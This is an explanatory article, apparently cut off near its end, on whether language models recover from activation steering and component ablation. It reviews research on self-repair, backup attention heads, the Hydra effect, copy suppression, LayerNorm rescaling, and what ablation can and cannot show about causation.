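# Whether language models return to default behavior after internal perturbations

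## What is an internal nudge, and what would count as a return to default?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can change the numbers it computes while it is running. Some do this to alter the model's behavior without retraining it, and others remove part of the model to learn what that part contributes. Later stages of the computation may cancel some of the change, or an answer may start off course and then return to the model's usual behavior. Whether this happens affects how long researchers can control the model's behavior and how much they can learn by removing a part.

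### From text to the next token

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

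vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can directly read what a much earlier layer added. The state of the stream for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

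Layers can only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention units do this, reading a piece of information and writing out its negative, perhaps to free up room. An internal nudge therefore persists unless something in the model counteracts it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this procedure as a single equation. The program then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again for the new token.

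Attention links that new token to the old ones. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. The match between query and key sets how much weight an earlier token gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, each step needs only the newest query but all the keys and values, so programs store the old keys and values in a key-value cache rather than recompute them. An entry normally stays in the cache as the model first computed it, including any disturbance present at the time. The new token's residual stream starts afresh from the vector for that token, so earlier events can affect it only through the cache and the choice of tokens already made.

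### Adding a vector, removing a part

A nudge, or perturbation, is any deliberate change to a model's activations during a run. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes in its definition of steering.

One way to nudge a model is to add a steering vector. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

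h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction associated with some behavior, and α is the strength of the push. Suppose a hotel wants its chatbot to sound more cheerful. An engineer collects pairs of prompts that differ only in mood, averages the activations for the cheerful ones, subtracts the average for the flat ones, and uses the difference as v. Adding αv at a middle layer while the model answers a question about late check-in should make the answer more cheerful. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so engineers usually choose α by trial and error.

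Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Each latent has a direction that can be added to the residual stream, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as angry language or the name of a city. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) ranks latents by how much more active they are on text that shows the target behavior than on neutral text, sums the directions of the top few and scales the result to length one.

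The other way to nudge a model is ablation, which removes something. A model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" will usually continue with "John". A researcher who suspects that one attention head carries the name forward can disable that head and measure how far the probability of "John" falls. The later layers still need some input in place of the head's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text. Where a task allows it, researchers also use the head's output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

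Their reason for the search matters for recovery. An ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information that later layers need, or by what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement value carries false information. An output taken from a sentence about Paul may lead the later layers to process the prompt as if it were about Paul, or may produce a mixture that never occurred in training. So a model that does well after an ablation might have made up for a real loss, or it might only have been insensitive to a false signal.

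The two methods overlap when a researcher ablates a direction, which can be done by subtracting from h its component along v. This amounts to adding a multiple of v to the stream, with a strength that depends on the activation.

### How long the push lasts

An engineer also chooses which tokens to steer. With a switch m for each token t, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off, the formula becomes

h'ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

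Constant steering keeps the switch at 1 throughout. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) calls this the simplest strategy and also describes a decaying one, in which α starts high and shrinks as the answer goes on. Intermittent steering turns the switch on for only some tokens; Eshraghi and colleagues steer each token with a set probability. One-off steering acts briefly and stops. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) study what they call prefix steering, which covers a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) leave the activations alone and edit the key-value cache once, after the model has read the prompt.

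Belitsky and colleagues describe a steering vector's effect as spreading vertically, through the remaining layers of the current token, and horizontally, into later tokens. After a one-off nudge, only the horizontal traces remain, in the altered cache entries and in any words the model chose differently because of the nudge. Under constant steering, each token gets a new push in addition to the traces of all the earlier ones, and the effects can compound until the text degrades. Returning to default under constant steering therefore means overcoming a push that is still being applied, not just the traces of an earlier one.

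### Three places where recovery could occur

Recovery across layers would take place inside the computation of a single token. To look for it, a researcher runs the model twice on identical text, once untouched and once with a nudge, and measures the distance between the two activations at every later layer. The default in this case is the unperturbed run, which supplies an exact vector for comparison. Because layers only add, the gap at any later layer has a simple form:

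gap = αv + the sum of all changes in the later layers' outputs

If the later layers produce the same outputs as they would have without the nudge, αv reaches the end of the residual stream unchanged. For a complete return, the changes in their outputs must add up to −αv. After an ablation, the changes must likewise cancel the starting gap, which is the replacement minus the component's normal output. Relative measures can mislead because, if the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer, a nudge of constant size becomes a smaller share of it even when no layer has responded to the nudge.

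Recovery across tokens is a return to default behavior over the course of an answer or a conversation. Distance between activations is a poor measure of it, because the texts generated with and without the nudge soon differ and their tokens no longer correspond. The natural measure is a behavior score tracked over the tokens, such as a classifier's rating of how cheerful each sentence is. The default is the model's usual behavior on that prompt. Since models sample tokens at random, this is a distribution of answers, and estimating it takes many samples generated without the nudge.

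A simple equation helps to fix what return would mean. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, assume that s, the degree to which the activation points toward the target behavior, develops as follows:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)β₀ + gmₜ + noise

The constant β₀ is the unsteered equilibrium, g is the shift that one steered token produces, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over from one token to the next. Once steering stops, each token multiplies the gap to β₀ by φ on average. If φ is 0.9, about 35 percent of the gap is left after ten tokens and 12 percent after twenty; if φ is 0.5, only 3 percent is left after five. Under constant steering, the score settles g/(1 − φ) away from equilibrium, which is ten times the effect of a single steered token when φ is 0.9.

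Eshraghi and colleagues use the equation as an approximation to prove that their steering method is stable. The equation is not evidence that models return to default, because choosing any φ below 1 already assumes a return. Real text might behave differently. A cheerful opening stays in the context, and if it makes more cheerful text the most likely continuation, the answer could settle at a second resting level and never return to the default.

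Recovery during further training is a separate case. An ordinary nudge doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation with an empty cache trivially starts from the same model. Recovery during training is interesting only when a change has entered the weights or the nudge is active during training. Some nudges can easily be turned into weight changes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adding a steering vector to the activations in an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias, a constant stored among the weights. A researcher can make such a change, train the model further on other material, and test its behavior on a fixed set of prompts before the change, after it, and after the extra training.

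Here the default is the behavior the model had before the change. For a chat model, that mostly means its default persona, the helpful-assistant character it shows when nothing pushes it away. How firmly the model is held to that persona is an empirical question. The usual behavior on a particular prompt can also differ from the persona. If a user asks for a story told by a pirate and an engineer steers the model toward legal prose, the answer could drift back to the pirate's voice, which is the usual behavior on that prompt, or to the polite assistant, which is the default persona. Measuring only the decrease in legal prose would not distinguish between these two kinds of return.

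Recovery in one of these places does not imply recovery in another. If later layers completely cancel a layer-10 nudge by layer 30, the next-token prediction is normal and the model has recovered by the distance measure. But the disturbed keys and values from the layers in between remain in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. If the cancellation is only partial, the remaining push might be just enough to make the model open with "Unfortunately", and the rest of the answer has to follow from that word. The text can also recover when the activations do not. A vector might reach the top layer undiminished at every token where an engineer adds it, and the text might still return to normal soon after the steering stops, because each new token starts with a clean stream. Neither result is much evidence about whether training would remove an implanted change. Training alters the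 weights to reduce prediction error or raise a reward on the training material, so it may preserve a change that does no harm there.

### What homeostasis would require

Such a return might be called homeostasis. According to *Stratodynamics*, the physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term in 1926 to describe how bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood pressure within a range. *Homeostatic medicine* divides the feedback system behind it into four parts: the variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a specified value, and effectors that push the variable back toward that value. The scheme is not limited to living things, and *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* mentions cruise control as a common application of the term.

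For a language model, the claim would require a set point, a level that the activation or behavior moves toward from different starting positions. If steering makes one answer too cheerful and another too gloomy, both should end up near the same mood. The claim would also require a response that grows with the deviation. Doubling α should produce a stronger opposing change in the later layers, and reversing v should reverse that change. A component that subtracts the same amount of cheerfulness from every text, steered or not, fails this test. Finally, the deviation from the set point must shrink.

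Partial recovery is compatible with regulation. Eshraghi and colleagues built a controller that has all the parts in the physiologists' list. It reads s at each token, subtracts the reading from a chosen set point, keeps a fading average of recent errors, and makes steering more likely when the answer lags behind the set point. Within the range of settings they prove stable, the averaging reduces the lasting error but generally cannot remove it. Their controller sits outside the model, and its designers picked the set point. Whether training has produced anything similar inside language models is still an open question.

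A curve can fall back to its old level whether or not anything is actively correcting the disturbance. A cup of coffee cools toward room temperature, and cools faster the hotter it is, without a thermostat. The equation for s behaves the same way when the switch is off. Apart from noise, each step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, whatever the mechanism. In physiology, *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues that the data on blood calcium and glucose, two textbook cases of homeostasis, do not support set points even though the levels are stable. For a model, stronger evidence of active correction would be a component that changes its output because of the disturbance and in the direction that opposes it.

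Redundancy can also be mistaken for regulation. *Homeostasis*, by the physiologist Billman, describes how interacting feedback systems in the body back each other up, so that the failure of one part need not be catastrophic. But a model could withstand the ablation of one attention head simply because another was already supplying the same name, without the second head doing anything new. Self-repair, in which downstream components change to make up part of the ablated component's contribution, is closer to regulation, provided that their change scales with the loss.

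## How do other components make up for one that is removed?

Researchers first noticed self-repair while tracing how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) from the right name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts.

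Three heads in the later layers did most of the last step, which was to attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. To make sure they had not missed any, the researchers disabled all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now wrote the right name to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already looked much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

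*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that backup heads contribute more when the name movers are removed. On the paper's prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' own contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The small drop therefore does not mean that the name movers had mattered little. When the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, did not activate the same backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is disturbed.

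### Suppression that eases off

GPT-2 Small also has heads that attend to the right name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict a second "love". The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behavior and kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

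Copy suppression automatically produces self-repair. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the prediction of "John" weakens, so the suppressing heads reduce it less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the ablation, and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the total increase.

The backup heads respond differently. The name movers' output normally draws the backups' attention away from the names, so when it is removed, the backups attend to the names more and copy them. It is less clear which part of the output has this effect. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the part that directly encodes the right name, most backups hardly changed, so some other part must be controlling them.

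### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which could teach the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

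One study measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later components respond to the change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it ought to be at least as large, since ablation also removes input that later layers might need.

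When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention output promoting that token was gone. The response was strongest when middle layers were ablated, and there the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The size of the ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs.

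So dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues also used a small piece of algebra to show that two quite different designs can look alike under ablation. Suppose an early component contributes x and a later one contributes f, so that the output is

y = x + f

Suppose an early component outputs x, a later component outputs f, and y is their sum. If f is always −x, the later component cancels the early one, and y is zero whether or not x is present. If f is zero when x is intact and equals x's normal value when x is removed, y stays at that value. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the later component is a backup only in the second.

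### How much repair happens on ordinary text?

Name puzzles and factual prompts are narrow tests, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads on text like the models' training data. Later work usually starts from their definitions.

With the final rescaling held fixed, the logit of the correct next token depends linearly on the residual stream, so every component that adds to the stream has its own share:

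direct effect of a component = w · (the component's output)

Here w is the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Ablating a head changes its direct effect by ΔDE and the logit by Δlogit. If nothing later responds, the two changes are equal. Rushing and Nanda define the discrepancy as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, resample ablation usually replaces its output with one that adds about nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

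Redundancy alone does not count as self-repair here. If two heads each add 0.5 to the "John" logit regardless of what the other does, ablating one lowers the logit by the full 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda ran the test on a million tokens with Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Ablating a head often reduced performance by less than its direct effect would predict. This also happened in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Since a typical head matters for only a few tokens, they also looked at the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on those tokens too.

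The repair was usually partial, so ablation still did some damage on average. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the repair could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the damage from ablation had no clear relation to the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

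### Repair from rescaling

Pythia-1B showed repair even when the removed head was in the last layer. The attention heads and MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so no component comes after a last-layer head. This suggests that LayerNorm contributes to the repair, because it is the only step left before the logits. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to the stream's length.

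Let r be the final stream, L the direction for the correct token before rescaling, and ΔH the change in the head's output. Before and after the ablation, the logits are

logit = (r · L) / S

logit′ = ((r + ΔH) · L) / S′

Measured at the original scale, ΔDE is (ΔH · L) / S. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, and ΔDE is −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling makes up 0.29 of the 0.5 lost, although no other head or neuron changes its output.

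This works only if the ablation shortens the stream, making S′ smaller than S. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components are correlated. When one head strongly promotes the correct token, others tend to promote it too, so their outputs point in similar directions and removing one shortens the sum. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91 percent under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap each token's percentage to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

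The figure also overstates how much the effect helps, because rescaling multiplies every logit, not just the correct one. In the example, suppose a rival token has a logit of 13 that the head does not affect. The rival rises to 13.26 while the correct token falls to 14.79, so the correct token's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.53. Without rescaling, the lead would have been 1.5. Rescaling therefore raises the correct token's logit by 0.29 but its lead by only 0.03. The lead matters because probabilities depend on the differences between logits.

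Studies that score the lead this way find a smaller role for rescaling. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes to rescaling at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) puts its effect at no more than 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, where the normal lead is over 4. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale on the names task, the backups still grew about 80 percent as much. These studies also differ in tasks and models, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap.

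### Neurons that erase less

The second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, is the MLP version of copy suppression. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, so self-repair is 0.7x.

A few neurons can do much of the compensating. In four models, Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head shortly before the final MLP layer and ranked that layer's neurons by how much they compensated. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Most of the top neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model. The top neurons vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M,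 no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer shift slightly, in directions that mostly cancel out.

Anti-erasure doesn't replace any of the support lost to ablation. In the example, the head and the neuron together supplied 0.3x, and ablation removed exactly 0.3x. The head's direct effect overstated its contribution to the final answer. A backup head, by contrast, adds support that was missing before the ablation. The self-repair formula counts both in the same way, which affects what researchers can conclude from an ablation.

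*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another source of compensation, inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so weight taken from one token goes to the others. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, its output is 1. If a researcher blocks attention to the first token, the second gets all the weight and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher blocks attention to both tokens. This can hide the importance of an earlier component that determines where the head attends, because the head gets the same information from another token. Edin and colleagues saw this in every model they tested.

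### Do the backups switch on?

Most of these experiments compare only two conditions, with a component present and with it absent. Those two conditions are not enough to tell whether a later component responds only when something fails or in proportion to any change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the disturbance.

They used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and asked each whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of levels, which they call doses and write as λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has the value it would take on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about the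 answer. They then measured the contribution E of individual later neurons and parts of attention heads, and fitted a straight line to each:

E = own + γλ

The term "own" is the later unit's contribution when λ is zero. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit follows the disturbed neuron. If γ is negative, the unit counteracts the neuron, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight.

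Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and used them to predict the values at two intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend, but adding a curved term to the fit barely changed the slopes. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later heads they could test on the names task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already present rather than recruiting other components.

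The evidence for a proportional response is good but limited. The true-or-false test covers one task and one token, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the 81 units because those units write words related to truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be lower elsewhere. The responses also level off at doses beyond −1, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not fit the proportional pattern.

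Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the backup name movers as dormant, but their measurements fit the counterweight account fairly well. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed. A unit with an "own" term of 1.7 and a slope of −1.1 would contribute 0.6 at λ = 1 and 1.7 at λ = 0, much like the backups before and after ablation. So a counterweight can also be a real backup if its own support remains once the opposing signal is gone.

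A linear response passes two of the tests for homeostasis because it grows with the disturbance and reverses when the disturbance does. For example, a unit that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 it receives reduces any change of 1 to 0.3, whatever the signal's starting value. This damps the change without requiring a set point, a stored record of what the signal should have been.

### Does repair weaken in larger models?

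Gupta and colleagues split the repair into its parts and compared models of different sizes. They ablated the heads that copy the right name and kept an exact account:

loss of lead = contribution removed − eased suppression − backup response − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the backup response for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest. The backup response here is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers.

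Gupta and colleagues then studied six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Because the copying heads vary in strength, the researchers adjusted each ablation to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits. They measured the loss with every component free to respond, then with the main backup heads held at their normal outputs, and finally with the suppressing heads held as well.

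| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss, all free to respond | Loss, backups held | Loss, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means the right name ended up further ahead than before the ablation. All three smaller models overcompensated in this way. In the three larger models, the output lost more than half of the removed contribution.

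Part of the reason is that larger models have less suppression to release. The suppressing heads normally remove the equivalent of 25 percent of the lead in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with about 5 percent at 12 billion. Backup heads are still active in the largest model, where holding them fixed raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the combined contribution of the responding heads rises by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover most of the helpful response at 12 billion parameters, but only one at 1 billion. This suggests that changes in opposite directions may be canceling out, though they have not tested this. They found a similar decline with size in OPT, a second family of models.

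Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 7 billion parameters and compensated for about 70 percent of the loss at its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size compensated for about a third. McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers, used factual prompts, and measured one token's logit instead of its lead over a rival token, and any of these choices could help explain the gap. The Pythia results are a good reason not to assume that self-repair in a small model carries over to a large one. They don't establish how much self-repair remains in today's leading models, since the largest model in the comparison had only 12 billion parameters.

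Some abilities may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (*Where Animacy Lives*, 2026) reports a search for the connections that four models use to represent whether something is animate. After removing those connections, the researchers repeated the search and found no strong, compact replacement in any of the four models. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

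### Why would a model have this ability?

A model never loses a head in normal use, so it is odd that training should prepare it for the loss. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that if training updates occasionally break a component, a model that can compensate would have an advantage, even when trained without dropout. They have no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to make the same correction, and the first to make it also leaves a signal that it has been made. If a researcher ablates that head, a later head makes the correction instead.

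Two of their experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the first, they fed one head in GPT-2 Medium its own output as extra input. The head's contribution fell in proportion to the amount they added, as expected if the output signals that the work is already done. In the second, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, skipping the layers in between, and the backups began to copy the name. The backups also copy names on some ordinary text, so replacing the regular name movers is not their only function.

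Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Some tasks need several heads to act in sequence, and there may be too few later layers to repeat that sequence. They also had the impression that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, were not repaired. Later work by Gong and colleagues complicates that impression. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they took an incomplete set of induction heads and added the heads that became more important after the main ones were removed. In all eight models, this restored more of the behavior than adding random heads did.

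Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If many heads learn overlapping functions, some can replace a missing head even if the model was never trained with heads missing. This explains the attention example well, since the same information is available in two places. It does not explain why a backup head would contribute more after another head is removed. That requires some link between the two heads, such as the negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

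Other forms of repair look like side effects. Rescaling helps because components are correlated and an ablation shortens their sum, so it need not serve any purpose. Suppression may be useful in an undamaged model. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it limits overconfidence or crude copying, and they found that removing the direct effect of their main suppressing head changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Suppression may also be related to the correction between neighboring layers in ordinary runs, the subject of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

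Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in the four smaller Pythia models. The right name's lead climbs above its final value in the middle layers, and later layers bring it back down. In the two largest models, the lead keeps growing through the final layer. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with this overshoot, which suggests that suppression develops to correct the overshoot and that repair after an ablation is a side effect. But this is only a correlation. To test whether the overshoot causes suppression, someone would have to alter the overshoot during training and see whether suppression still develops.

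## What can ablation still show when other parts compensate?

Researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does. They remove it, see what the model can no longer do, and conclude that the component did that job. Self-repair undermines this inference, because removing a component that matters a great deal in the intact model can do little damage if other parts compensate. An ablation can also damage performance on a task to which the component contributed nothing, by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

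Suppose two attention heads can supply the name "John" in the sentence about the apple. Head A normally adds 2.0 to the logit for "John", and head B adds nothing. If a researcher removes A, B begins to copy the name and adds 1.4. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by only 0.6, removing B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. A researcher who ablated each head separately and added up the effects would account for only 0.6 of the 2.0 and would miss B's role.

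### Direct and total effects

A has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The total effect includes B's response, so an engineer who wants to delete A to make the model smaller needs that figure. The direct effect helps explain how the intact model produced "John".

The direct effect misses components that affect the prediction only through other components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, a paper on fast ways to estimate ablation effects, point out that a component acting on any token before the last has no direct effect on the prediction.

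Rushing and Nanda find it unclear what the "true effect" of a component would be if the model fully repaired its loss. They also say that partial repair is less of a concern in the many studies that only try to identify which components belong to a circuit, the small part of the model that performs a given task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so one of them still stands out when the model partly repairs its loss. A, at 0.6, would stand out if most heads scored 0.01. B would not, and neither would a component whose loss the model repaired completely.

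### Preemption and overdetermination

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it would happen with the other and would not happen without it. Ablation directly tests the second condition. Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary.

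Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either could break the bottle, it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if we test each throw by asking whether the bottle would have broken without it, neither throw appears to matter. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as contributing to an effect without being necessary for it. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's never touches the bottle, although it would have broken it a moment later.

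Heads A and B are a case of preemption, where A corresponds to Suzy. Mueller also classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Overdetermination would occur if two active heads each sent 2.0 to a later neuron whose output levels off at 2.0. Removing either head alone would not change the neuron's output.

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination. A researcher can find the active component A, remove it, and look again for components that have become important. Under overdetermination, ablating any one of the causes alone has almost no effect, so the researcher can't identify a first component to remove. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parallel causes in these models usually add up, so ablating any one of them changes the result somewhat.

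Mueller's second problem is that a component can strongly affect a later one that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder.

A remedy is to measure the effect on the later component. Mueller tried this in Pythia-70M with a latent that promotes the next item in a sequence. An earlier circuit had included the latent but nothing that fed into it. By measuring effects on the latent's own activation, Mueller found earlier latents for particular numbers and for lists of numbers. However, a graph containing every local dependence soon becomes too large to interpret.

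### Damage that comes from the replacement

Another head, C, could write nearly the same vector on every text. C carries no information about names, but later layers rely on that constant vector. Zero ablation removes it, and the logit for "John" might fall by 1.0, more than it fell when A was ablated. Mean ablation keeps the constant in place, so the logit would barely fall.

Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation partly because it takes the model furthest from its usual states. Mean ablation can also take the model outside those states. In an example that Mueller borrows from Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the center of the circle, a point the model never reaches.

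Researchers also have little control over how much signal an ablation removes. Ahmad and colleagues show this with their dose scale, on which 1 is a neuron's normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that 2 is neutral. Setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2 on the true statement, a "false" signal at twice the normal strength. On the false statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of 2, which doubles the correct signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but when a neuron's two values hardly differ, even a small offset from their midpoint is a large dose.

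Resample ablation at least gives the component an output that it produces on some real text, though that output may carry false information. The optimal ablation of Li and Janson chooses the least harmful constant c:

importance of A = (lowest average loss over all c, with A's output set to c) − (average loss of the intact model)

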